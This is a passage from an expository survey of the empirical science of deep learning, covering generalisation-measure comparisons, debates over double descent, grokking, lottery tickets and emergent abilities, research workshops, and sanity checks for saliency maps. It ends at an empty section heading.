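Most papers that proposed a measure tested it on only a few networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, which are designed for images. For the main analysis they varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With three choices for each, there were $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. They trained every network to about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. They also folded the batch normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure, to guard against the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues had described.

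They scored the measures with Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking −1 and a random one about 0. Here is an invented example with four networks.

| Depth | Learning rate | Generalisation gap | Measure |
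|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Low | 14 | 4 |
| Shallow | High | 12 | 5 |
| Deep | Low | 8 | 1 |
| Deep | High | 6 | 2 |

Of the six pairs, the measure correctly ranks all four that combine a shallow and a deep network, but it gets both pairs of equal depth wrong, so $\tau=(4-2)/6\approx0.33$. The measure does little more than separate shallow networks from deep ones, although this value of $\tau$ looks like modest success.

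Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed $\tau$ among networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, and called the average over the seven hyperparameters $\Psi$. In the example, $\tau$ is 1 when only the depth changes and −1 when only the learning rate changes, so $\Psi$ is 0. On their real networks, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have had a $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

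Some results contradicted the theory behind the measures. The number of parameters had a $\Psi$ of −0.154, so larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. A measure from a well-known bound, based on how far each layer can stretch its input, had a $\Psi$ of −0.434. The best measure in the main comparison, a version of sharpness scaled to the size of the weights, had 0.516. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gaps plus random noise of about two percentage points gave 0.487.

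Even a high $\Psi$ could mislead. A higher learning rate might reduce both sharpness and the generalisation gap without sharpness having any influence on the gap. Jiang and colleagues addressed this with a conditional test,

$$\mathcal K(\mu)=\min_{|S|\le 2}\frac{I(V_\mu;V_g\mid U_S)}{H(V_g\mid U_S)}$$

where $V_\mu$ records which network of a pair has the higher measure, $V_g$ which has the larger gap, and $U_S$ the values of the hyperparameters in a set $S$. The fraction is the share of the remaining uncertainty about the gap that the measure removes once those hyperparameters are known. The score is the lowest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters. The scaled sharpness again did best, with 0.054, while the noisy ranking scored 0.164.

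The test ignores the direction of a correlation. In the invented example, the measure always ranks two networks of equal depth in the wrong order, which is as informative as always ranking them correctly. The test also holds at most two of the seven hyperparameters fixed, so the others could still drive both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues called $\Psi$ only "a small step" towards finding causes, and noted that they had studied small convolutional networks on two image datasets. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) also covers transformers, and uses versions of sharpness that rescaling cannot change. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data that differed from their training data.

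### The worst case

A measure that predicts well on average can still fail consistently in some settings. The best measure in Jiang's study scored 0.762 when only the learning rate changed but 0.148 when only dropout did. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers should judge a measure by its worst result, because a theory is only as strong as its weakest part. If a measure is always right in 99 settings and always wrong in the hundredth, its average error is 1% but its worst-case error is 100%.

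They compared 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each test used two configurations that differed in one respect: width, depth, learning rate, number of training examples or dataset. They trained ten networks with each configuration from different random starting points and counted how often each measure ranked a pair wrongly. They discarded tests in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from chance, which left only 328 of the 4,000 tests of width.

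Every measure failed completely in at least one test, predicting the wrong direction for every pair of networks. Most measures correctly tracked the effect of changing the number of training examples, but in small networks some measures based on the size of the weights rose with more data, although more data generally reduces the generalisation gap. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had already found this fault in leading generalisation bounds and argued that uniform convergence might be unable to explain deep learning. Theorists often defend loose bounds on the ground that they may still rise and fall with the gap, but these bounds were loose and also moved in the wrong direction as data was added.

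The two large studies contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. Most of Jiang's networks used dropout and none of Dziugaite's did. Dziugaite and colleagues also filtered out noise and pooled the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, they found no measure that did much better than a coin flip on average when depth changed, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several. So a measure's success can depend on which networks researchers train. Dziugaite and colleagues used the failures to find the limits within which each measure works, so even one failure among thousands of tests can be useful, though it may seem a harsh reason to reject a measure.

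After these studies, a good correlation across a handful of similar networks was no longer convincing evidence for a theory of generalisation. Its proponents needed to test many networks, varying one setting at a time, and report where the prediction failed. Passing this test would show only that a measure predicts generalisation. To show that it is a cause, someone would have to change the measure and nothing else. The rescaling of Dinh and colleagues does this to sharpness, and generalisation does not change. Dziugaite and colleagues give a similar example for the size of the weights in a linear classifier. Doubling every weight after training doubles a standard bound on the error but leaves every prediction the same. The bound may still be a good predictor when the weights are not altered after training, so accepting only causes would also exclude some useful measures.

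Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found the same weakness in the path norm, which had done fairly well in Jiang's comparison. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output, so the rescaling in the two-weight example does not affect it. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. With one optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With another, Adam, it was around 0.1 and moved up and down. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm returned to at least 100,000, but the test error barely changed.

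Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a measure to report how it responds to a new optimiser or learning rate, whether it ranks harder datasets as harder, and whether it keeps drifting after the training error reaches zero. They accept that the choice of optimiser can affect generalisation and that a good measure should respond to it, provided that the network's predictions change too.

### Wilson's case against the mystery

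Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that the random-label experiment never called for a new theory. His simplest example is a polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$, fitted by minimising

$$\text{data fit}+\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. The penalty grows with the power, so the polynomial uses high powers only if the data demand them. It draws a sensible curve through orderly data and can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours simple solutions without forbidding complex ones. He also reproduced the partly randomised CIFAR-10 results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is not a neural network, and he extends the argument to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

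These examples show that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. They do not show that networks behave this way for the same reason, since Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for low powers into the loss himself. For networks he relies on a theorem that is decades old. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in a countable class satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac1{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

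where $R$ is the true error, $\hat R$ the training error and $n$ the number of training examples. The weights $P(h)$ express a preference among classifiers that someone must fix before seeing the data. If shorter descriptions get more weight, then $\log\frac1{P(h)}$ is roughly the length of the compressed network in bits, times 0.69.

For example, take 50,000 training images and a $\delta$ of 0.05. If the trained network compresses to 1,000 bytes, the square root is about 0.24, so the true error is at most about 24 percentage points above the training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes cannot compress below about 166,000 bits, because the labels alone contain that much information. The square root then exceeds 1, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing.

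Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these enormous networks were simple. In a 2021 follow-up they proposed that any measure of generalisation should distinguish natural data from randomised data. Wilson replies that compressed size is a precise formal measure of simplicity and also makes this distinction. He cites work by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used a bound based on compressed size to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

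Zhang and Louis examined the terms of that bound and found that most of its value came from the compressed network's many errors on its own training data. The complexity term hardly changed as the number of training examples grew. They concluded that the bound might reflect the compression method more than the reason the original network, which makes almost no training errors, generalises. They prefer a related bound based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data, which did track the difficulty of different datasets. However, they computed it with a Gaussian process, so it cannot capture the effects of the optimiser or of the features that a network learns.

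Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise the appeal to simplicity itself. The classical theorems are about simple classes, whereas in many recent explanations training selects a simple network from a very large class. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that "simplicity" in these explanations is some property of a single network, such as small weights or a short description, with no theorem connecting it to generalisation. This criticism applies less to Wilson than to most, because he does have a theorem about single networks. But his guarantee applies only once training has produced a network that fits the data and compresses well, and it does not explain why training should produce one. He cites evidence that larger networks end up more compressible than smaller ones, and describes the reason as an open question.

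## Workshops for experiments on deep learning, and the dispute over what they should explain

Neither the random-label experiment nor the large comparisons of generalisation measures that followed it improved a system or proved a theorem. Conference reviewers had established ways of judging proofs and benchmark scores, but not papers whose only contribution was an experiment. From 2019, researchers organised workshops for such papers. Researchers later disagreed about which subjects to study, because several of the most popular puzzles, including double descent and grokking, rarely cause problems for people who train networks for practical use.

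### Networks as natural phenomena

The organisers of the 2019 ICML workshop *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena* asked researchers to study deep networks as physicists, astronomers and biologists study nature. They wanted papers to isolate a phenomenon, describe it quantitatively and then replicate or falsify it. They also invited tests of common beliefs, such as "sharp local minima do not generalize well", and hoped to catalogue these beliefs in a form precise enough to measure. They asked only for empirical work, not new theorems or training methods.

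Hanie Sedghi organised the workshop with nine colleagues, including Rahimi, who had made the alchemy speech eighteen months earlier; Aleksander Madry, from the team that tested internal covariate shift; and Samy Bengio, who co-wrote the random-label paper.

In December 2019, NeurIPS hosted "Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning", a workshop meant to get theorists and engineers talking to each other. Its five organisers, from Facebook, DeepMind, Google and a French physics institute, describe it in *Post-Workshop Report on Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2020). Theory had its own session, and the organisers also encouraged three kinds of paper that conferences tended to reject: negative results, simplified versions of practitioners' models for theorists to study, and theoretical work explained for practitioners. They received 45 submissions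 and accepted 27.

In one of the accepted papers, Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos left a network's layers at their random initial values and trained only the batch normalisation parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale and shift each unit's output. The network still reached high accuracy on real data. Few people would use such a network in practice, but the result shows that these two parameters can have a surprisingly large effect on performance.

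Some theorists prove guarantees under strict assumptions, while others study networks as physicists study a complex system, to find out how they behave and where they fail. Sagun and colleagues also report that participants in the panel discussions valued both approaches but said the field systematically undervalued the second.

The organisers held the workshop again at ICLR in 2021, as *Science and Engineering of Deep Learning*. They replaced "meets" in the earlier title with "and" because they found it increasingly hard to distinguish science from engineering. They asked which scientific and engineering practices the community should promote, and what effects those practices have outside research.

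### A prize for experimental science

In *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* (2022), Preetum Nakkiran and Mikhail Belkin, both at the University of California, San Diego, took the number of such workshops as evidence that the main conferences were failing this kind of work. They pointed out that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for scientific work without theorems, did not mention it in their latest calls for papers, and gave reviewers no guidelines for it. Anyone could check these claims. Nakkiran and Belkin also wrote that reviewers often demand a better benchmark score or a "theoretical justification" from papers that need neither, but they based this on common knowledge and a few references, without counting reviews.

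They gave two reasons why theorems alone would not be enough. The first is that deep networks are too complex for current mathematics, a problem physicists also face with many systems. The second, which they call a definitional barrier, is that a theorem about how networks learn from natural images would need a definition of "natural image", and nobody has one. An experimenter can still test several collections of photographs and see whether the same thing happens in each, much as biologists study life without a precise definition of it.

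Nakkiran and Belkin proposed that conferences create a subject area for the experimental science of machine learning, with its own best-paper award. They excluded work that was mainly theoretical or aimed mainly at applications, since other venues already served both. They wanted papers whose main purpose was to understand learning systems, and gave examples:

- a surprising experiment, with or without an explanation
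- a general conjecture that unifies several experiments, as Kepler's laws unified observations of the planets
- a refinement of a known phenomenon, such as a wider test or a counterexample
- a precise version of a common intuition, with a test of it
- a new measuring tool.

By their definition, an experiment is surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts, closer to 20% than 99%, would predict its result wrongly. A single reviewer cannot poll the field, so they suggested imagining that most experts are told either the true result or its opposite. Under this test, a paper deserves publication if the experts would believe either one, because it settles which is true. The noise experiment on batch normalisation would probably have passed, since most researchers at the time accepted the explanation it contradicted.

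Nakkiran and Belkin also advised reviewers to judge only the claims a paper makes. In their view, a paper that reports a surprising experiment should not be rejected for offering no theory. A reviewer who wants another experiment should say which claim lacks support and which experiment would supply it. For conjectures, their ideal was a "theorem without a proof", a statement precise enough to be provable in principle.

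### Papers that refute their own hypothesis

Later in 2022, Arno Blaas, Sahra Ghalebikesabi and five colleagues organised a NeurIPS workshop on falsification, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. They recalled the comparison with alchemy, and their call for papers cited Nakkiran and Belkin but was much narrower than the earlier calls. Authors had to state a hypothesis about deep learning, drawn from first principles or earlier work, and then show by experiment that it was false. The organisers also encouraged them to find out why it had failed. They quoted Popper's warning that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them, and should count only if they come from risky predictions. Researchers had spent three years finding easy confirmations of this kind for internal covariate shift.

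Sheheryar Zaidi presented a study of re-initialisation, which means resetting weights to new random values during training. Earlier papers had reported that it improves generalisation, yet few practitioners use it. Zaidi and his co-authors trained more than 15,000 image classifiers to find out when it helps. It helped consistently when they used no other regularisation, which fits the earlier reports. Once they had carefully tuned data augmentation, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, it added little or nothing, so practitioners had good reason not to use it. But when some of the training labels were wrong, it helped even alongside the other techniques.

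Simran Kaur continued the argument about sharpness in a talk on $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. For the one-parameter loss $(2\theta-6)^2$, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 8. Kaur and her co-authors changed the batch size and learning rate together, which changed $\lambda_{\max}$ without affecting generalisation. Very heavy dropout lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ and could make generalisation worse, while batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering $\lambda_{\max}$.

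Dinh and colleagues had already separated sharpness from generalisation by rescaling weights after training, which a critic could call a trick. Kaur's team separated them by changing settings that practitioners routinely adjust. Their experiments show that a lower $\lambda_{\max}$ is neither necessary nor sufficient for better generalisation, but cannot show that sharpness has no influence, because each setting also affects other things.

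### Criteria still under construction

The most recent series began in December 2024 with the NeurIPS workshop *Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks*. Zahra Kadkhodaie, Florentin Guth, Sanae Lotfi and four colleagues organised it. Its keynote speakers included Belkin, Sedghi and Kolter, who gave his defence of alchemy there.

The organisers of the 2024 Science of DL Workshop asked in their *Call for Papers* for experiments on real-world datasets that test a hypothesis about the inner workings of networks, supply observations for theorists or establish a new regularity. They explicitly welcomed papers that neither proved a theorem nor improved on the best existing performance. Papers could be up to four pages long, and the workshop was non-archival. The posters included *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* and *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders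 of Different Sizes*.

The Science of DL Workshop's *Workshop description* concedes that reviewers can check a proof or compare two accuracy figures, but that the criteria for judging the significance of a scientific experiment "are still developing and forming". It argues instead from past successes. The random-label experiment, the discovery that imperceptible changes to an image can fool a classifier, and scaling laws all came from controlled experiments and led to a great deal of theoretical and applied work. These examples show that such experiments can be very important, but they are less help to a reviewer judging a new submission, whose consequences are not yet known.

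The Science of DL Workshop's organisers did state criteria for one prize, the *Debunking Challenge*, which offered $1,000 for a paper that contradicted a common belief about deep learning. The judges considered how widespread the belief was and how much the paper added to understanding of it. Entrants had to summarise the belief in terms that its supporters would accept, which made it harder to win by attacking a caricature.

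The workshop's second edition took place in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Its eight organisers included Jamie Simon, first author of the paper that proposes a learning mechanics (Science of DL Workshop, *Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning*, 2026). The organisers added simple mathematical models, reproductions of earlier results and new experimental tools to the list of suitable work (Science of DL Workshop, *Call for Papers*, 2026).

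The Science of DL Workshop also replaced its debunking prize with one for work that promised a practical benefit. Its 2026 *Challenge* invited authors to show how scientific understanding could improve a model's performance, or to describe concretely how it might. The workshop still accepted papers with no practical benefit.

### Signs of influence

Sedghi, who organised the 2019 workshop, spoke in 2024, and Andrew Saxe, who spoke in 2019, was an organiser in 2024. The workshops also had to compete for their places. ICLR 2026 selected 40 of 151 workshop proposals, according to LNCC's *ICLR 2026 Workshops Open Opportunities for Paper Submissions*.

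The main conferences have moved some way towards what Nakkiran and Belkin wanted. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors submitting to its main track to choose a contribution type, and one option is "Negative Results", which has a high bar for significance and originality. The *Call for Papers* for COLM, a conference on language models, lists "Science of LMs" as a topic, with grokking and emergent capabilities as examples.

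It is much harder to show that the workshops caused this. NeurIPS says it wanted to encourage a diversity of papers, and other people were campaigning for the same changes. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated Nakkiran and Belkin's complaint as still valid two years later. It is also unclear how many of the papers were written because of a workshop. Yiding Jiang presented his team's comparison of generalisation measures at the NeurIPS workshop in 2019, but the team probably didn't train thousands of networks just for a one-day meeting. A good test would compare how purely experimental papers fared in conference review before and after the workshops, but such papers were hard to count while the conferences had no category for them.

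### Phenomena that rarely occur in practice

Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar, of the University of Cambridge, also want more scientific work on deep learning, but they object to what researchers choose to explain. Their ICML 2025 position paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, takes its definition of a phenomenon from the 2019 workshop and narrows it to "edge cases", which defy intuition but rarely appear in practical applications. Its examples are double descent, grokking and lottery tickets.

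By June 2025, the three papers that introduced these phenomena had a combined 7,272 citations. At the three largest conferences of 2024, 389 main-track papers contained the name of at least one of the phenomena. That count includes passing mentions, so it is a better measure of how familiar the ideas are than of how many people study them.

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that even a narrow explanation of a phenomenon may be valuable if the phenomenon causes trouble in practice, because the explanation helps to fix the problem. Otherwise, a narrow explanation may be worth no more than the solution to a puzzle, unless it improves a theory about deep learning in general.

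### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that a model's test error follows a U-shaped curve as the model gains parameters. The error first falls, because the model can capture more of the pattern, and then rises, because the model starts to fit the noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues kept adding parameters past the point at which a model fits its training data exactly, and the test error fell again. They named this double descent, although others had noticed it earlier.

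The effect does not require a neural network. Trevor Hastie and colleagues analysed it in linear models. Suppose a linear model has $p$ independent random features, $n$ training examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training labels. When several settings of the coefficients fit the data equally well, the fitting method picks the smallest. For large $n$ and $p$, the part of the test error that comes from the noise is about

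$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p}\ \text{ if } p<n, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n}\ \text{ if } p>n$$

With 100 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, the formula gives these values:

| Features | Error from noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 110 | 10 |
| 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near 100 features, the model can only just fit every example, and fitting the noise takes huge coefficients. With 1,000 features, many sets of coefficients fit, and the smallest set spreads the noise thinly over all the features. The total error also includes any part of the true pattern that the model misses. In this simple case, that part grows once the number of features $p$ exceeds the number of examples $n$, so more features do not always help.

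Penalising large coefficients removes the peak if the penalty is the right strength. Practitioners nearly always regularise, if only by stopping training early, and Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that this is why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show double descent. They add that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a nonlinear model's complexity, in which case the double descent curve partly results from the choice of horizontal axis. Researchers are still studying a related effect over the course of training, as in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026).

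Double descent did change a general belief, however. An engineer who trusted the U-shaped curve would stop enlarging a model once its test error began to rise. If the error can fall again, a much larger model may be worth trying. Jeffares and van der Schaar see the real benefits of the research as this change in belief and the new work on memorisation and on models that fit noise without harm.

### Grokking

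Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic-like operations, such as addition modulo a prime number, with part of each table held back for testing. The networks soon got every training example right, but their accuracy on the held-back entries stayed low for a long time. It then rose to nearly 100%, long after most people would have stopped training.

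In ordinary training, unlike in grokking, accuracy on the test data roughly follows accuracy on the training data. Grokking weakens as the dataset grows, and Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings had failed. Researchers can produce it with other kinds of data, such as images, by starting training from unusually large weights. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that grokking looks less remarkable in plots of the loss than in plots of accuracy. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* cites a paper on grokking in the pretraining of language models, so the evidence on large models may still change.

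Neel Nanda and colleagues, who worked out the Fourier method in the modular-addition network, used their knowledge of it to measure progress inside the network. They found gradual improvement well before the test accuracy jumped. This suggests that sudden jumps in performance may be a sign of a poor measure of progress. Lucas Prieto and colleagues traced a different part of the problem to numerical instability in the softmax, the function that turns a network's final scores into probabilities, and developed a more stable replacement.

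### Lottery tickets

Engineers often prune trained networks by removing the smallest weights, which can make a network much smaller with little loss of accuracy. Training such a small network from scratch had seemed difficult. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin did it by training a full network, pruning it, resetting the surviving weights to the random values they had before training, and training the smaller network alone. The smaller network matched the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps. On small image datasets, it could be less than a fifth of the full network's size.

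Frankle and Carbin also ran a control in which they gave the surviving weights new random values. Those networks learned more slowly and did worse, so the original values mattered as well as the pattern of connections. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that happened to start with good values.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, a spotlight talk at the 2019 phenomena workshop, Hattie Zhou and colleagues showed that removing the right weights from an untrained network could raise its accuracy far above chance without training the remaining weights.

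Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that lottery tickets exist but see little direct use for them. To find one, a researcher first has to train the full network, so there is no saving. Years of work have produced no practical way to find tickets in advance, and current hardware may not run such sparse networks much faster. Frankle himself said in 2023, "Today I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets", though he thought the paper still held lessons about how to do science.

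Jeffares and van der Schaar credit the lottery ticket hypothesis with shaping research on pruning, quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) and methods that adapt a model by adjusting only a few parameters. The link to pruning is direct. The links to the other two rest on the general idea that a small share of the weights matters most, and Jeffares and van der Schaar do not show that researchers needed the hypothesis to arrive at that idea.

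### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Language models provide a more consequential example of a phenomenon that depends on how people measure it. Researchers had reported that larger models suddenly showed "emergent abilities" that smaller ones seemed to lack entirely. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

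Suppose the answer to a problem has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability $q$, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$. If $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to only 2.8%, so the model still seems unable to solve the problem. An equal rise in $q$, to 0.9, takes the share to 35%. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers therefore sees a sudden jump, even though the model's accuracy on each digit has improved steadily.

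Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same arithmetic answers with partial credit for those that were nearly right. The improvement with size then looked smooth. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric. This is strong evidence because they changed only the measurement.

The jumps can still matter. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number has little use for nine correct digits, so the practical change may be abrupt. But the argument undermines the inference from a jump in the score to a jump inside the model. To support that inference, a researcher would have to show that the jump still appears under measures that give partial credit.

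### An explanation by prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar made up a bad explanation to show how easily one can fit a curve. They rounded all of a network's parameters to whole numbers and counted the primes. On average over ten runs, this count closely tracked the network's test performance in a standard double descent experiment and a standard grokking experiment, although computing it requires no test data. A theorist could then propose that training favours prime-valued weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data.

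The number of weights that round to a prime is a proxy for the size of the weights, and encouraging primes would not improve a network. Most weights start close to zero, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime. In the grokking experiment, the weights grow late in training, at about the time that test accuracy rises, so more of them round to 2, 3 or 5. In the double descent experiment, the number of parameters also increases, which gives more chances for a prime.

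Many generalisation measures had likewise failed outside the settings in which their inventors tested them. The prime count is a more extreme case, because it matches two well-known phenomena and is still worthless as an explanation. A close match with a known curve is therefore very weak evidence for an explanation, especially when the person proposing it had already seen the curve.

On this view, a perfectly accurate explanation can be useless. A complete record of a network's activations and gradients accounts for any phenomenon but would not help anyone build or understand another network.

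### Preregistration and rival explanations

Among other remedies, Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they run the experiment. This would quickly rule out the prime numbers, since nobody would have predicted them in advance. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop paper by Jessica Forde and Michela Paganini, had similarly argued, with physics as its model, that researchers should state hypotheses before testing them and estimate uncertainty.

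They also want researchers to compare rival explanations. Different teams have explained grokking by changes in how a network represents its data, by the growth of its weights, and by a shift from one style of learning to another. Each team tends to present its own account and makes little attempt to reconcile it with the others. Some accounts may describe the same process in different terms, while others may make incompatible predictions that an experiment could test. Shared code for the standard experiments would help, as would journals and conferences that reward careful descriptions of where a phenomenon occurs and where it stops.

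Above all, an explanation should predict something beyond the case that inspired it. In the paper's checklist, authors state how artificial the conditions have to be to produce the phenomenon, which general theory it challenges, and what their explanation predicts in other cases.

Jeffares and van der Schaar respond to the objection that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. They argue that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that researchers and funding bodies make such estimates all the time. They acknowledge that people may also study something out of curiosity, but think that few in deep learning do so with no hope of practical use. Nakkiran and Belkin, by contrast, propose a subject area that covers all learning systems, "even those never to be used but instructive to conceive", and in which the purpose of a paper is to understand them.

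### What artificial cases can isolate

The random-label experiment is in one sense an edge case, because nobody needs a network that has memorised random labels. But the experiment worked only because the labels were artificial. Real labels always contain some pattern, so a network's success with them cannot show whether it could also fit pure noise.

Nakkiran and Belkin describe this kind of work as isolating causes. Researchers remove factors from a complicated system one at a time to find out which ones produce a behaviour, or they look for the same behaviour in a quite different system. Sagun and colleagues report a similar view from the theorists at their workshop, who thought that most of the interesting phenomena already appear in very simple models, even linear ones. Double descent, for example, appears in such models. The theorists also warned that the output of a linear model with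 many inputs depends only on the averages and correlations in its data, so the model misses any effect that depends on finer structure.

Jeffares and van der Schaar agree that artificial settings can test a general theory or provide a counterexample to it. The disagreement is smaller than their title suggests, and is clearest in how to interpret one result. Researchers have to inflate the initial weights to produce grokking on images, which Jeffares and van der Schaar count as a sign that grokking is artificial. The same experiment is also good evidence about a cause, since changing the initial scale of the weights switches grokking on and off. It doesn't show whether that cause matters in ordinary training, which someone would have to test at ordinary scales.

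## Explanations that look the same for a network with random weights

Interpretability researchers can test a method by applying it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that explains what networks learn should give a clearly different result for it than for a trained network. In 2018 a team ran this test on saliency maps, a popular way of explaining image classifiers, and some widely used methods failed. Later tests found similar problems with probes and sparse autoencoders.

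### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an image most affected a classifier's output. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as training does, but holds the weights fixed and varies the image:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $S(x)$ is the network's score for a class, such as "bird". The gradient has one entry for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. For a two-pixel image with score $3x_1-2x_2$, the map is $(3,-2)$, so brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it.

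Saliency maps persuaded people because they often highlight what a person would look at. If a map traces the outline of a bird in a photograph, viewers may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape. Any method that draws outlines would give the same impression, because viewers already know where the bird is. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a related criticism by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, that heatmaps build intuitions about a model but often yield no claim that an experiment could refute.

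### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first compares a trained network's saliency map with one from the same architecture using random weights. In the main version, they randomised the output layer first and worked down to the input, drawing a new map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

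The second test randomises the labels, an idea the team took from Zhang and colleagues' experiment on memorisation. They trained one network on the true labels and another on shuffled labels until the second got more than 95% of its training examples right, then compared the two networks' maps for the same images. If the map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network had learned from randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

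The team compared maps using four measures. For two of them, it ranked the pixels by importance and correlated the rankings, once with the signs of the values and once without. The other two compared the maps' visual structure and the directions of their edges. To check the measures, the team compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
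|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the formula above | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially with random labels |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient entry by its pixel | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by the image | Mixed |
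| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the image | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |

The team also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor looking at a map could not have told whether it came from the trained network.

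The results are mixed because multiplying a gradient by the image gives zero at every black pixel, whatever the network computes, so a digit can stay visible even when the signs change. Suppose four pixels at the edge of a white digit have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1. A trained network's gradient might be $(0.3,-0.4,0.6,0.5)$ and a random network's $(-0.2,0.5,-0.7,0.4)$. Multiplying by the image gives $(0,0,0.6,0.5)$ and $(0,0,-0.7,0.4)$. Both maps show the digit, and they differ mainly in sign, which a viewer who looks at the strength of the highlighting will not see. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps, with signs kept, fell to zero almost as soon as the team randomised the top layers, while a person could still make out the bird after several more steps.

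Guided backpropagation failed even though it does not multiply by the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no network, and found them strikingly similar. They then worked out the gradient for a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides one small filter over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby units are switched on. In a uniform area these units all behave alike, but along an edge the pattern changes, so the architecture alone can produce a convincing outline in the map, even if the filter is random.

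### Replies to the sanity checks

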